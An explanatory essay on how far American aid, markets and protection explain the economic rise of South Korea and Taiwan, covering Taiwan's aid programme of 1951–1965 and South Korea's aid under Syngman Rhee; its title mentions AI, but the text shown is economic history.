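# How far American patronage explains the rise of South Korea and Taiwan, and what that suggests about being courted by powerful AI

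## Two poor frontline states and the possible reasons they grew rich

South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, rose from poverty to high income in the second half of the twentieth century. Around 1950 each faced a communist rival that claimed its territory, and each came to rely on American money and protection. By 2019 average income in both had passed two-thirds of the American level. Economists and historians broadly agree on these facts but disagree about why the two grew rich. Some credit the United States, which supplied aid, soldiers and customers, while others credit what Koreans and Taiwanese did for themselves or inherited from Japanese rule.

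In this dispute, a patron is a powerful state that gives a weaker one money, markets or protection in return for alignment. A client state is formally independent but relies on a patron for its security or solvency. A frontline state is a client that directly faces the patron's rival or the rival's ally, as South Korea faced North Korea and Taiwan faced the People's Republic of China.

### From Japanese colonies to American clients

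Japan annexed Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. Both colonies shipped rice and sugar to Japan. In the 1930s Japanese companies also built steel, chemical and power plants in the colonies, far more in Korea than in Taiwan. Japan's surrender in 1945 ended its rule over both.

The United States and the Soviet Union then divided Korea at the 38th parallel, and two hostile governments formed on either side. Gray (2014) recounts in *U.S. Aid and Uneven Development in East Asia* that the line cut the South off from the country's heavy industry, its major coal deposits and almost all of its generating capacity. Japanese managers and technicians left abruptly. By 1946 food prices were a hundred times their prewar level, and in 1948 the new southern state fought rebellions on Cheju island and at Yosun. North Korea invaded in June 1950, and the war lasted until 1953. Only a small corner of the southeast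 escaped physical damage, and it filled with refugees. Living standards fell below those of the Second World War and did not return to that level until 1957.

In 1945 Taiwan came under the Chinese government of the Kuomintang, or Nationalist Party. The island's governor put more than 90% of the economy under state monopolies and largely shut the local Taiwanese out of it, and in February 1947 they revolted. Meanwhile, the Kuomintang was losing a civil war to the Communists on the mainland. In 1949 its leaders, officials and army retreated to Taiwan, and one to two million people arrived on an island of six million. Wholesale prices in Taipei rose 3,500% that year alone.

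American backing for Taiwan's government was far from certain. The State Department wanted to leave room for relations with the new regime in Beijing, and the military wanted a friendly Taiwan but would not at first commit resources to it. The Korean War settled the matter. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait within days of the North Korean invasion, and the United States signed defence treaties with South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954.

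### The growth record

The Penn World Table, an academic database of national income, adjusts for inflation and differences in living costs, so its figures can be compared across countries and decades. The table below draws on two of its editions. Figures for the first and last years are in 2017 prices and come from Our World in Data's *GDP per capita, 1950 to 2019*. Those for the two middle years are in 1985 prices and come from an older edition, which the economist Dani Rodrik used in a much-cited study, *Getting interventions right* (1995). Because the price bases differ, figures are comparable only within each pair of years.

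| Income per head | About 1950 (2017 dollars) | 2019 (2017 dollars) | 1960 (1985 dollars) | 1989 (1985 dollars) | Growth per year, 1960–1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,112 | 42,219 | 883 | 6,206 | 6.8% |
| Taiwan | 1,621 | 46,761 | 1,359 | 8,207 | 6.2% |
| Mexico | 5,065 | 18,737 | 2,798 | 5,163 | 2.4% |
| Ghana | 3,869 | 5,363 | 873 | 815 | −0.5% |
| Philippines | 1,478 | 8,449 | – | – | – |

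Over the longer period, South Korean income grew about 38-fold and Taiwanese income about 29-fold. Mexico's grew less than fourfold and stayed at roughly 30% of the American level throughout.

The early figures are rough. Those for "1950" are best read as early 1950s, because national accounts in several countries began a few years later. The two editions also differ on Ghana. The newer one makes it more than three times as rich as South Korea in the early 1950s, while the older one puts the two level in 1960. Whether South Korea was once poorer than Ghana, as is often said, therefore depends on which price estimates one accepts, though what happened after 1960 does not.

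Starting in 1962, Taiwan grew by 6% or more a year for 32 years and South Korea for 29, according to *Escaping the periphery* (2018) by the political economist Robert Wade. His earlier *Governing the Market* (1990) shows Taiwan rising from 85th to 38th in the world income rankings between 1962 and 1986, and South Korea from 99th to 44th. Few countries have made such a climb. Of 101 countries that the World Bank classed as middle-income in 1960, only 13 had reached high income by 2008.

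Their incomes have since diverged a little. At market exchange rates, Taiwan's income per head overtook South Korea's in 2025 for the first time in 22 years, reaching about $38,700 by an estimate reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling Behind*. The International Monetary Fund expects the gap to exceed $10,000 within five years, according to IntelliNews's *Taiwan to significantly outpace South Korea by widening GDP per capita margin* (2026).

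### Why dollars were scarce

Most policy disputes of the 1950s and 1960s were about foreign exchange, the dollars and other currencies that a country can spend abroad. A poor country that wants factories has to buy machines, fuel and raw materials from foreigners, who will not take its money. It can earn dollars by exporting, borrow them, or receive them as aid. In the 1950s South Korea exported almost nothing and Taiwan only about a tenth of its output, and few lenders would have trusted either to repay. American aid was the main source of foreign exchange for both.

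An overvalued currency makes such a shortage worse. Suppose the government fixes the dollar at 50 units of local money when buyers would pay 100. A manufacturer who spends 80 units making a shirt and sells it abroad for one dollar gets 50 units and loses 30. An importer who gets a dollar at the official price pays 50 units for goods worth 100 at home. Exports fall and demand for imports rises, so officials must ration dollars by licence. Each licence is then worth money, which gives well-connected firms good reason to spend their effort on winning them.

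Devaluation, a cut in the official price of the currency, removes the distortion, but it can also make a country look poorer overnight. World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Republic of Korea* put South Korean income at $158 in 1960 and $94 in 1961, the year of a large devaluation. In constant prices, income rose by almost 4% that year, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. Statements that a country was "richer" or "poorer" in 1960 often rest on current-dollar figures like the first two. The Philippines was still ahead of South Korea after both currencies had fallen. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Philippines* puts its income at $264 in 1960 and $164 in 1962, when South Korea's was $106.

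Governments short of dollars had two broad strategies. Under import substitution, the state taxes or bans foreign goods such as cloth so that local mills supply the home market instead. An overvalued currency helps those mills by making imported looms cheaper. The easy stage ends when local firms have filled the home market for simple goods, and the country still needs dollars for machinery. Export promotion uses devaluation, cheap credit and duty-free access to imported materials to make selling abroad profitable. A government can pursue both at once, protecting a firm at home while subsidising its exports, and much of the argument over South Korea and Taiwan is about how far their governments did that.

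### The rival explanations

American patronage could have raised incomes through four channels:

- Money: grants and loans paid for imports that the clients could not otherwise afford.
- Market access, meaning the terms on which a country may sell its goods in the patron's market, gave exporters buyers.
- Protection: a security guarantee, which is a commitment by treaty or stationed troops to defend the client, relieved it of part of the cost of defence and may have reassured investors.
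- Pressure for reform: American officials could practise conditionality, making aid depend on named changes of policy.

These channels may have worked against each other. A government that is given dollars has less need to earn them, so the money may weaken the case for reform.

The domestic explanations begin with Japanese colonial rule, before the Americans arrived. *Korea's first industrial revolution, 1911–1940* (Cha and Kim, 2011) estimates that output per head in colonial Korea grew by 2.3% a year from 1911 to 1940, while farming and other primary production shrank from 69% to 42% of the economy. These figures include what Japanese owners produced, so they are a poor measure of how Koreans lived. But colonial rule also left behind schooling and management experience. Wade reports that between 50% and 70% of Korean and Taiwanese children attended elementary school by 1940, against about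 2% in French-ruled Vietnam. He adds that Korean factories regained their prewar output fairly quickly because Koreans who had been middle managers in Japanese companies knew how to run them.

Among the possible domestic causes, land reform broke the power of landlords and calmed the countryside. Schooling gave employers literate workers. Households and firms saved a rising share of income, which paid for investment. The state steered credit to chosen industries and protected them, while private firms did most of the building and selling.

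The two lists overlap. Colonial administration counts as domestic only in that Americans did not bring it. Gray describes the land reforms as American-sponsored, and American aid made up for domestic saving when it was low.

Scholars weigh these causes very differently. The historian Bruce Cumings makes the strongest claim for patronage. *The origins and development of the Northeast Asian political economy* (Cumings, 1984) argues that Korea and Taiwan rose within two successive systems of foreign dominance, first Japanese and then American. Both systems limited what a smaller state could do, but the American one left room for a client to rise. His main evidence is that the two countries developed in similar ways. He notes that specialists on each country call its success unique and explain it by local traits, so they cannot say why two such different societies developed in parallel. The sociologist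 Immanuel Wallerstein's phrase "development by invitation" expresses a similar idea, that a few countries got an opportunity others never had because they were on the front line of the Cold War. Cumings asks those who credit the political skill of small states why it worked in Korea and Taiwan but not in Guatemala or Burma. His own account faces a similar difficulty, since the United States dominated Guatemala too.

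The economist Anne Krueger gives patronage a smaller, preparatory role. In Gray's summary of her work, aid supplied South Korea with savings in the 1950s and let it enter the export drive of the 1960s with little foreign debt and a credit rating that attracted private lenders. In this orthodox account, growth came from trade once governments stopped penalising exporters. The World Bank's 1993 study, *The East Asian Miracle*, broadly agreed. It credited the region's governments with low inflation, schooling and sound finance, called openness to trade the critical factor, and judged that policies to promote particular industries "generally did not work".

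Alice Amsden, an economist who studied South Korean industry, held nearly the opposite. She argued in *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990) that governments succeeded by deliberately getting prices "wrong". Both countries nationalised their banks, which let officials hold down interest rates for favoured investors. Wade's account of Taiwan likewise centres on what scholars call a developmental state, in which a capable bureaucracy directs credit and protection towards industrial growth and holds firms to results. But he also credits American aid with a great deal, including financing land reform, slowing inflation and strengthening state planning, so he belongs to neither camp entirely. His 2018 paper argues that rulers built such states because they had a communist threat close by, few natural resources, and a population whose discontent the enemy could exploit, a combination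 usually called systemic vulnerability.

Rodrik argues that investment, rather than exports, drove growth in both countries. Investment in each rose from around 10% of output in the late 1950s to 30% in 1980, while productivity grew at a respectable but unremarkable 1.2% a year in South Korea and 1.8% in Taiwan, within the range of Latin America. Most of the growth therefore came from accumulating capital. He attributes the investment boom to governments that solved a coordination failure, in which no firm invests because each needs others to invest first. A parts maker, for instance, will not build a factory without an assembler to buy from it, and the assembler will not build one without local parts. The governments used subsidies, official guidance and public enterprises to get both to invest, in societies that were already well schooled and fairly equal. Exports followed because each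 country had to pay for the foreign machines that investors needed. Rodrik's *Trade Strategy, Investment, and Exports* (1995) sets out this sequence as a formal model.

How much credit American patronage deserves depends partly on whether exports or investment came first. If exports drove growth, the open American market may have been indispensable. If investment drove it, more of the credit goes to the governments that organised it and to whoever supplied the dollars for the early machinery. Even then, South Korea and Taiwan needed foreign buyers, because a country cannot pay for thirty years of imported machines with aid alone.

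### Three tests

The simplest way to test an explanation for growth is to check its timing. Growth should follow the supposed cause after a plausible delay. A reform cannot have caused a surge that began before it. Slow growth afterward is weaker evidence against a cause, because a dam or a school built with aid may take a decade to raise output.

An explanation for growth can be tested by checking whether similar countries with the same cause also grew. A frontline position may have brought South Korea and Taiwan American money and, separately, frightened their rulers into governing well. Because the two influences arrived together, only comparison with other countries can help separate them, including some that had heavy patronage and poor results and some that did well with little patronage. These countries stand in for the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without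 the cause in question. None is a perfect match, so a single contrast can weaken an explanation but seldom disproves it.

The remaining test is whether anyone can trace how American pressure worked. If it changed a policy, the records should show a dem, threat or offer, a government that had been unwilling, and a later change in what firms did. If the government was already considering the policy, the pressure deserves less credit. Such records also help avoid false precision about how much each side contributed. When a machine needed both American money to buy it and a Taiwanese engineer to run it, no percentage can divide the result between them, but one can still ask how hard each would have been to replace.

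## American aid to Taiwan, 1951–1965

Taiwan is a good case for judging what American money could do, because the United States gave it a great deal of aid for fifteen years and then stopped. Washington had suspended aid in 1949, as the Nationalists lost the mainland. On 15 June 1950 the British consulate at Tamsui reported that rich refugees were leaving the island, the American consulate was planning an evacuation, and the government would soon collapse without American help (quoted in Tsong-min Wu, *美援與台灣的高成長* [American Aid and Taiwan's High Growth], 2023). North Korea invaded the South ten days later, and aid to Taiwan soon resumed.

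### Size and contents of the programme

Lee and Chang (2014), in *US Aid and Taiwan*, put American aid from 1950 to 1967 at almost $4 billion, or nearly 12% of the island's output. Military aid was 60% of the total. The table gives their figures in millions of dollars and yearly averages calculated from them.

| Period | Economic aid | Economic aid per year | Military aid | Loans as share of all aid |
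|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1955 | 628 | 105 | 704 | 2% |
| 1956–1960 | 501 | 100 | 1,064 | 8% |
| 1961–1967 | 458 | 65 | 616 | 24% |

Other counts of the economic aid differ somewhat, depending on the years and programmes they include. Taiwan's government put the total at $1.4 billion, according to Taiwan Review's *Economic Milestones* (1965), while Wu's *美援* (American Aid, 2023) gives $1.7 billion for 1949 to 1966.

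American aid was large relative to Taiwan's economy. The CIA's *Economic Progress in Taiwan* (1968) estimates that economic aid from 1951 to 1965 averaged 6.5% of national output a year. It paid for a third of imports and equalled about 35% of gross investment, the total spent on new buildings, machinery and stocks of goods.

Most of the aid arrived as ordinary supplies. Project aid pays for a named undertaking, such as a dam, while non-project aid supplies goods for general use. Gray, citing the American economist Neil Jacoby, reports that the non-project share was 83.6% in 1951 and fell to a low of 55.5% in 1959. Fertiliser made up more than half of the $20.5 million of economic aid that arrived in 1950, followed by soybeans and raw cotton. By Lee and Chang's count, raw materials for farms and factories made up 73% of aid goods up to 1965, machinery and other capital goods 21%, and consumer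 goods 6%. About a quarter of economic aid was surplus American crops, supplied under Public Law 480.

The terms of the aid became stricter. Almost all of it was a gift until the late 1950s. Loans from 1958 to 1961 carried no interest, and Taiwan could repay them in its own currency over 40 years. From 1962 it had to repay new loans in dollars. The programme also sent nearly 3,000 engineers, technicians and others abroad for training, which cost little compared with the goods it supplied.

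### From a shipment of cotton to a power station

Suppose the United States agrees to supply $1 million of raw cotton. It pays the merchant in American dollars, so Taiwan's government spends none of its own dollars. When the cotton arrives, a Taiwanese spinning mill buys it with New Taiwan dollars. At the 1960 rate of 40 to the American dollar, the mill pays NT$40 million.

The payment went into an account of counterpart funds, local money raised by selling aid goods and spent on agreed purposes. American and Taiwanese officials managed the account together. The government was originally supposed to deposit the local value of each shipment from its own revenue. But it had fallen $100 million behind on such deposits before it left the mainland, and it was still short of revenue in the early 1950s, so most of the money came from buyers of the goods.

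The officials might then lend the NT$40 million to the state-owned Taiwan Power Company, which would use it to pay builders and buy local cement for a power station. The turbines come from abroad, so the company needs a separate grant or loan in dollars to buy them. As the company repays the NT$40 million, the officials can lend it again.

One shipment of cotton has now supplied a mill and helped finance a power station. Only the cotton came from America. The power station's builders and cement were Taiwanese and could have gone to other projects. The counterpart money, raised by selling the cotton, let the government pay for them without raising taxes or printing money.

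Counterpart accounts took in about NT$33 billion between 1951 and 1965, roughly a third of it from surplus crops. Electricity was the first priority for American aid, and Taiwan Power received $244 million of the $356 million that Wu counts as aid to infrastructure. Fertiliser plants and sugar mills also borrowed heavily, since sugar and rice were Taiwan's main exports and both crops needed fertiliser.

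### How the sales restrained inflation

The civil war had drained goods from Taiwan and driven the hyperinflation of 1949. In June of that year the authorities exchanged 40,000 old Taiwan dollars for each new one and limited the number of new notes. Wholesale prices, which had been rising by an average of 57% a month, then rose much more slowly. But the government still had refugees and an army to support. In January 1950 it spent 160,000 taels of gold, at least five tonnes, and its deficit that year was almost a third of central spending.

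Selling aid goods helped hold down prices by giving people more to buy and taking money out of circulation. The cotton mill's NT$40 million could not push up other prices while it sat in the account. When officials spent it on a power station, the money returned to circulation, but the government had paid for the work without issuing new notes. By December 1964, counterpart funds made up 72% of all deposits at Taiwan's Central Bank.

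By about 1953 the deficit had shrunk and the pressure on prices had eased. Economists disagree about how much aid contributed. Irwin (2021), in *How Economic Ideas Led to Taiwan's Shift to Export Promotion*, attributes the end of hyperinflation to the government's currency programme. Lee and Chang give more weight to the recovery of production and the arrival of aid. Aid cannot explain why inflation slowed in late 1949, because Washington had suspended aid by then. It better explains why hyperinflation did not return despite the government's large deficits.

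### The Council on US Aid and the push for private firms

The Council on US Aid, which the cabinet had created in 1948 to work with the American aid mission, ran Taiwan's side of the programme. The council was so important partly because the ordinary economic agencies were weak. The Central Bank had shrunk from more than 5,000 employees to 140, had no branches on the island, and had lost most of its records in the Taiwan Strait. With American support, special committees of officials from different agencies made economic policy during the 1950s.

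The United States also asked for exact annual figures on national income, public accounts and the budget, and it paid to train people who could produce them. This helped the ministries take over from the special committees in the 1960s. American aid therefore helped build the capable bureaucracy that some scholars credit, rather than the aid, for Taiwan's rise.

American officials wanted private firms to lead Taiwan's growth. The ruling party preferred state ownership, and Irwin finds that the government had little interest in promoting private business. The Americans had leverage because they could withhold aid the government needed. Gray argues that this leverage was especially strong in the early years, when the aid administration was the only part of the American government willing to commit resources to the Nationalists. Under American pressure, the state financed entrepreneurs in cotton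 textiles and flour milling and set up a loan fund for small industry. Gray cites the economist Samuel Ho's judgement that private firms would probably not have become the main source of growth without this intervention.

Up to 1963, state companies received 68% of the loans in local currency and 92% of those in dollars. The government also resisted some American requests. Lee and Chang describe how it raised fertiliser prices as the Americans wished but refused to privatise the Taiwan Fertilizer Company or end a scheme in which farmers bartered rice for fertiliser. American officials also proposed funding private companies for deep-sea fishing, but the companies couldn't afford the boats. The government instead had one company build and run a 350-ton tuna vessel as an example, and Taiwanese and Japanese investors followed.

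According to the CIA, private investors accounted for more than two-thirds of domestic investment in Taiwan by the late 1960s, compared with less than a third in India and Pakistan. American pressure seems to have done more to make room for new private firms than to break up state-owned ones.

### Jacoby's evaluation

As the aid mission prepared to leave, the Agency for International Development, which ran the aid programme, asked Jacoby to evaluate the programme. He was dean of the business school at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had advised President Eisenhower (Hamilton, *Book Reviews*, 1969). He turned his report into a book, *U.S. aid to Taiwan* (Jacoby, 1966). Its appendices include sets of growth models for three counterfactuals: no aid, light aid, and no military burden.

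Economists then commonly made such estimates with the Harrod–Domar model. Krueger, in *Aid in the Development Process*, describes it as one of two foundations of the early belief in aid, along with the view that poor countries were poor largely because they lacked capital. In its simplest form:

growth rate = share of output invested ÷ capital–output ratio

The capital–output ratio is the amount of new investment needed to raise yearly output by one dollar. If a country invests 20% of its output and the ratio is 4, it grows by 5% a year.

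This calculation applies Jacoby's method to figures from the CIA and Hamilton rather than to his own inputs. Aid was 6.5% of output and equalled 35% of investment, so investment was about 18.6% of output. The economy grew by 7.6% a year, which implies a capital–output ratio of 18.6 ÷ 7.6, or about 2.4. Without aid, investment would have been 12.1% of output and annual growth 12.1 ÷ 2.4, or roughly 5%.

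The table extends the calculation to light aid and a small army. Light aid means half the actual amount. With a small army, defence is assumed to take 3% of output instead of the actual 9% or so, and the other six percentage points go to investment.

| Illustrative case | Investment, share of output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 18.6% | 7.6% |
| No aid | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Half the aid | 15.3% | 6.3% |
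| Actual aid, small army | 24.6% | 10.1% |
| No aid, small army | 18.1% | 7.4% |

The loss looks larger per person. Taiwan's population was growing by 3.3% a year, so removing aid would have cut growth in output per head from about 4.2% to 1.6%. Starting from 1951, Taiwan would then have needed 36 years, until 1987, to reach the output per head that it actually reached in 1965.

Such results depend largely on the method. A Harrod–Domar model ties growth to investment, so aid equal to 35% of investment must account for 35% of growth. Lee and Chang report a lower estimate by the economist Kuo-shu Liang, who also used a Harrod–Domar model and attributed 20% of growth between 1953 and 1969 to aid. His period includes four years after the main programme ended, which probably explains part of the difference.

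Jacoby, who evaluated the programme for the United States, wrote that "economic policies are far more important than the amount of external aid", a line that Wu quotes. K. Y. Yin, one of Taiwan's leading economic officials, gave the money more credit. He said in 1961 that American aid was clearly the most important reason for the island's high growth, because development needed funds and aid supplied them. Jacoby's list of reasons for the programme's success includes the high level of aid, the active use of American influence over economic policy, and Washington's decision not to use aid to press for political reform. Lee and Chang object that he saw the programme from the American side and neglected how far Taiwan made its own choices.

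### What would have changed without aid

A no-aid model of this kind treats each dollar of aid as an extra dollar of investment, but some aid may have replaced saving. A government with aid can tax less, and a family that buys cheap American flour can spend more on other things. The CIA's figures fit this possibility, since gross saving rose from 9.2% of output in 1958 to 19.8% in 1965 while aid was falling. But incomes were rising too, and people often save more as they grow richer, so the figures do not prove that aid had held saving down. If each dollar of aid displaced half a dollar of saving, growth without any aid would have been 6.3%, the table's figure for halved aid, rather than 4.9%.

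Other assumptions probably make aid look less useful than it was. The calculation uses the same capital–output ratio with and without aid, but a cotton mill produces nothing without cotton, however much its owners have invested. Irwin estimates that exports paid for about 60% of Taiwan's imports in the 1950s. Gray, citing Ho, reports that aid covered nearly 80% of the gap between imports and exports from 1951 to 1965. A sudden end to aid in 1953 would have left existing factories short of materials and delayed new ones.

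Over several years, though, the government might have changed course. Irwin argues that aid made officials complacent about exports, since the United States was covering the gap. The CIA likewise concluded that aid had let them put off export promotion. Without aid, they might have reformed the currency before 1958 or rationed dollars even more strictly. Which they would have done matters more than the exact capital–output ratio, and it can't be calculated.

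The timing also suggests that aid money doesn't fully explain Taiwan's growth. Wu points out that aid arrived in 1950 but dates high growth from 1960, when exports began to expand. Some delay is reasonable, but a decade suggests that something else had to change. Wu believes it was economic policy, under American pressure.

Aid on Taiwan's scale was clearly not enough by itself to produce fast growth. Pakistan and India received comparable help, but neither was among the fast-growing economies, such as Japan and Israel, to which the CIA compared Taiwan. Foreign aid paid for 40% of Pakistan's imports and equalled about a third of its investment in the 1950s. In India it paid for more than 40% of imports and equalled a fifth of investment.

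### Who was responsible for the military burden

Taiwan's government spent more than half of its budget on defence. Economic aid supported this spending indirectly, because money from the sale of aid goods paid for other expenses and left more tax revenue for the army. Until the late 1950s, American economic aid was considerably larger than Taiwan's defence spending. The United States separately supplied nearly all the weapons, as military aid, for an army that numbered 600,000 in the 1960s.

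This complicates the no-aid comparison. In the table, Taiwan would have grown by 7.4% a year with neither aid nor a large army, almost as fast as it actually did. On those figures, economic aid did little more than offset the cost of the army.

Whether that makes aid a gift or a payment depends on who wanted the army. According to the CIA, the political purpose of all American aid until about 1956 was to create the economic conditions for shared security aims. To that extent, Taiwan was bearing costs for the United States. But the Nationalists also wanted a large army for themselves. In 1959 Wesley Haraldson, the head of the American aid mission, urged them to reduce military spending. They adopted a plan to hold spending at its 1960 level but did not follow it. When Congress reduced military aid in 1967, the Nationalists replied that cutting the army was politically impossible.

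Taiwan also could not simply have done without an army. The calculations for a small army assume that the island would have remained secure, and those without aid assume that the government would have survived. In June 1950, British diplomats doubted that the government could survive without American help. If they were right, the most valuable part of American support was keeping the government in existence long enough to invest, which a model of yearly growth leaves out.

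### Growth after economic aid ended

The State Department announced in May 1964 that economic aid would end, citing Taiwan's rapid growth. The formal programme closed on 30 June 1965, which gave Taiwan a year to prepare. After that, the United States still delivered aid it had already promised, along with surplus crops and weapons. The two governments also set up a fund of about $250 million for development over the next five years, using loan repayments and money from crop sales. In 1966 Japan provided a $150 million development credit.

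Growth continued, with output rising by more than 9% a year from 1959 to 1967 and exports by 22% a year from 1960 to 1966. Foreign capital usually paid for a third to a half of investment until 1962, but by 1965 domestic saving covered about 85% of it. Wu's *從經濟管制到出口擴張* (From Economic Controls to Export Expansion, 2023) puts growth in income per head at 6.8% a year from 1955 to 2000, the fastest of any country with data.

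Taiwan therefore did not need continuing economic aid to keep growing, though it may have needed the earlier aid. The power stations and trained staff remained after the programme closed, and manufacturers could now earn the dollars that earlier manufacturers had received from Washington. Military aid was also becoming easier to replace. The CIA expected the 1967 cut to cost Taiwan about $45 million, less than one month's export earnings.

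## American aid to South Korea under Syngman Rhee, 1953–1960

In the 1950s, South Korea received more American aid than Taiwan relative to the size of its economy, but grew more slowly. Its record is therefore the hardest to reconcile with the view that aid made the two countries rich. *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (Irwin 2025) cites Haggard, Kim and Moon's estimate that American aid paid for about 70% of South Korea's imports and 75% of its fixed investment between 1953 and 1961. In Taiwan, aid covered roughly a third of each. Yet South Korean output grew by only 4–5% a year, prices rose by around 30% a year, and exports fell from $40 million in 1953 to $16 million in 1958.

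Syngman Rhee, president from 1948 to 1960, had campaigned against Japanese rule from exile. His main goal was to reunite Korea, by force if necessary. The Korean War had damaged about 43% of the South's homes and a similar share of its industrial facilities, according to *Broad overview of US aid in Korea*, a history published by K-Developedia, a Korean online archive on development.

### Where the aid went

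The United States supplied almost all of the aid, at first partly through United Nations agencies. The table gives yearly figures in millions of dollars from Krueger's *The Developmental Role of the Foreign Sector and Aid* (1979). Some aid went into South Korea's reserves instead of paying for imports, so the shares are approximate.

| Year | Aid | Imports | Aid as share of imports | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
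| 1953 | 201 | 345 | 58% | 40 |
| 1954 | 180 | 243 | 74% | 24 |
| 1955 | 237 | 341 | 69% | 18 |
| 1956 | 294 | 386 | 76% | 25 |
| 1957 | 383 | 442 | 87% | 22 |
| 1958 | 321 | 378 | 85% | 16 |
| 1959 | 222 | 304 | 73% | 19 |
| 1960 | 245 | 344 | 71% | 32 |

A chapter in the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Korea's Economy* (2015) puts aid at 85% of imports for 1953–1961 as a whole, but in Krueger's figures aid reached that level only in 1957 and 1958. Aid from 1952 to 1958 came to about 8% of output at the official exchange rate. Steinberg reports in *Foreign Aid and the Development of the Republic of Korea* (1985), a study for the American aid agency, that this share could be twice as large at a realistic rate, because the overvalued won inflated the dollar value of output.

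The two governments disagreed about what to buy with the aid. Rhee's government wanted to spend 70% of it on repairing factories, while American officials put stable prices first. Flour and cloth could be sold at once, but a factory takes years to produce anything, and its builders' wages raise demand in the meantime. The Americans largely prevailed. By K-Developedia's count, only 19% of American and UN aid from 1945 to 1961 consisted of equipment and facilities, and the rest was food, materials and other supplies. Koreans later complained that this had kept the country dependent. But machinery and other capital goods made up only 21% of Taiwan's aid goods, so the small share of machinery in South Korea's aid cannot by itself explain why South Korea did worse.

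According to K-Developedia's *Korea's Experience as an Aid Recipient*, counterpart funds, which came from selling aid goods, supplied 30% to 53% of government revenue from 1954 to 1960 and about 70% of public investment and lending. In 1957 they brought in far more than taxes and other regular sources, which supplied 34% of revenue. American officials had to approve how the government spent these funds, so they took part in almost all of its economic decisions.

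The fall in exports is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. Minerals, mostly tungsten, made up three-quarters of exports in 1953 and accounted for $22 million of the $23 million decline by 1958. Krueger attributes part of that decline to lower world metal prices. The greater failure was that no other export grew enough to replace minerals.

### Why Rhee kept the won overvalued

When the Korean War began, South Korea agreed to advance won to the United Nations Command, the American-led force defending it, to spend inside the country. The United States repaid these advances in dollars at the official exchange rate. In Irwin's example, an advance of 100,000 won brought back $10,000 at 10 won to the dollar, but only $5,000 at 20. The troops needed Korean labour and supplies either way, so an overvalued won earned the government more dollars.

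Inflation increased South Korea's gain from the official exchange rate. The rate stayed at 18 won to the dollar from December 1953 until August 1955, while Korean prices roughly doubled. By early 1955 the United States had to pay about twice as many dollars for the same local work. The government then devalued to 50 won and held that rate for more than four years. In 1957, when economists thought a realistic rate would be 80 to 100, Rhee ordered officials to make whatever other adjustments were needed to keep it at 50.

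Overvaluation also widened the gap between imports and exports, which the government could ask Washington to cover. Krueger concludes that South Korean officials tried to keep this gap as large as possible. In public they argued that devaluation would make imports more expensive and feed inflation. That worry was reasonable in a country that relied on imported fertiliser and fuel, but it also gave officials a justification for a policy that kept the gap wide.

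Edwin Cronk, the chief American economic adviser in Seoul from 1956 to 1960, later recalled that nobody could make money by exporting at the official exchange rate. But from 1954 exporters could sell their dollars to importers at a special rate, which by 1957 had reached about 109 won to the dollar, above even the realistic rate. The official rate alone therefore cannot explain why exports stagnated. Krueger also points to the protected home market, where manufacturers could charge far more than foreign buyers would pay. No method of allocating foreign currency lasted more than eighteen months, and the resulting uncertainty about future imports protected home producers further.

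### Import licences as political favours

Cheap dollars were worth a great deal to anyone the government allowed to buy them. In 1958, by Krueger's estimate, cement sold in South Korea for 2.88 times its import price at the official exchange rate. A trader permitted to import $1,000 worth of cement at that rate would pay 50,000 won for the dollars and could sell the cement for 144,000. Tariffs and other charges, at the average for all imports, would take about 14,000 won, leaving about 80,000 for ordinary business costs and profit.

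The government tried several ways of distributing dollars. In 1954 it auctioned some of them, and bidders offered 46 to 69 won per dollar when the official rate was 18. Auctions give the profit to the treasury, but in 1955 the government replaced them with a lottery among applicants for import licences. By mid-1957 it was allocating dollars according to how many government bonds each bidder would buy. These methods covered only part of the trade. Even in 1960, the government's own imports and some aid goods came in at the official rate.

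Officials could thus trade access to dollars for political support. Irwin describes how Rhee's government gave favoured businessmen foreign currency and received kickbacks for his Liberal Party. Cronk remembered that anyone who got an import permit became an "instant millionaire". Gray traces these ties between officials and businessmen partly to the sale of former Japanese property. The United States had pressed for the sales to create private firms, but the government chose buyers through political connections.

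Rhee's government protected many industries in this way, but it had little in common with a developmental state. Irwin finds that the import controls grew out of improvised efforts to save dollars, not a plan to build up particular industries. The government also did not make protection depend on results.

### How a weak client held leverage over its patron

The United States could not easily use its aid to stop this, although it paid for most of South Korea's imports, including petrol, and could veto spending from the counterpart funds. A threat to cut off aid works only if the client believes the patron might carry it out. The United States had just fought a war to keep South Korea out of communist hands and could hardly let it collapse for lack of fuel and grain. Steinberg writes that the main American aim was to maintain an effective military command at the lowest cost, and that the two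 governments agreed on little beyond the survival of the state.

Rhee could also threaten to attack North Korea, and an attack might have restarted the war and drawn American troops back into it. Gray, citing the political scientist Jung-en Woo, describes how Rhee used this threat to exploit the conflict between America's aims of keeping a strong anti-communist state on the front line and making that state open up its economy. Edward Mason and colleagues, in a 1980 history of South Korea's modernisation that Steinberg quotes, called his approach "coercive deficiency", since the weaker his country was, the more dangerous it was for Washington to refuse him.

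American officials had more influence in Taiwan, whose government was less sure of Washington's support, but Rhee did not win every dispute in South Korea. Steinberg reports that the Koreans had the upper hand until 1956, after which the Americans used threats of large aid cuts to gain influence over efforts to control inflation. The Americans also largely got their way on what the aid bought, perhaps because they could decide for themselves what to ship, whereas changing the official exchange rate required Rhee's personal approval.

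The United States nevertheless had leverage over the exchange rate but was slow to use it. In January 1960 its embassy in Seoul began repaying advances at 65 won to the dollar without waiting for Korean agreement, and the South Korean government adopted that rate the next month. Cronk came to believe that Washington should have been much tougher and should have threatened to cut aid "to the very bone". Rhee might have backed down, but American officials would have been risking the survival of a state they were committed to defending.

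### The aid cut of 1957–1959

By the late 1950s South Korea was the largest recipient of American aid, and critics in Washington often called it a corrupt "sinkhole". North Korea seemed to be doing better. Irwin quotes an estimate that its income per head in 1961 was $160, twice the South's.

In 1957 Congress decided to cut foreign aid and shift from grants towards loans. Aid to South Korea fell by 42%, from $383 million that year to $222 million in 1959, and imports fell by 31%. Exports earned only $19 million in 1959, far too little to make up the difference. Growth slowed from 8.7% in 1957 to 2.1% in 1960, according to figures K-Developedia takes from the economic historian Dae-keun Lee.

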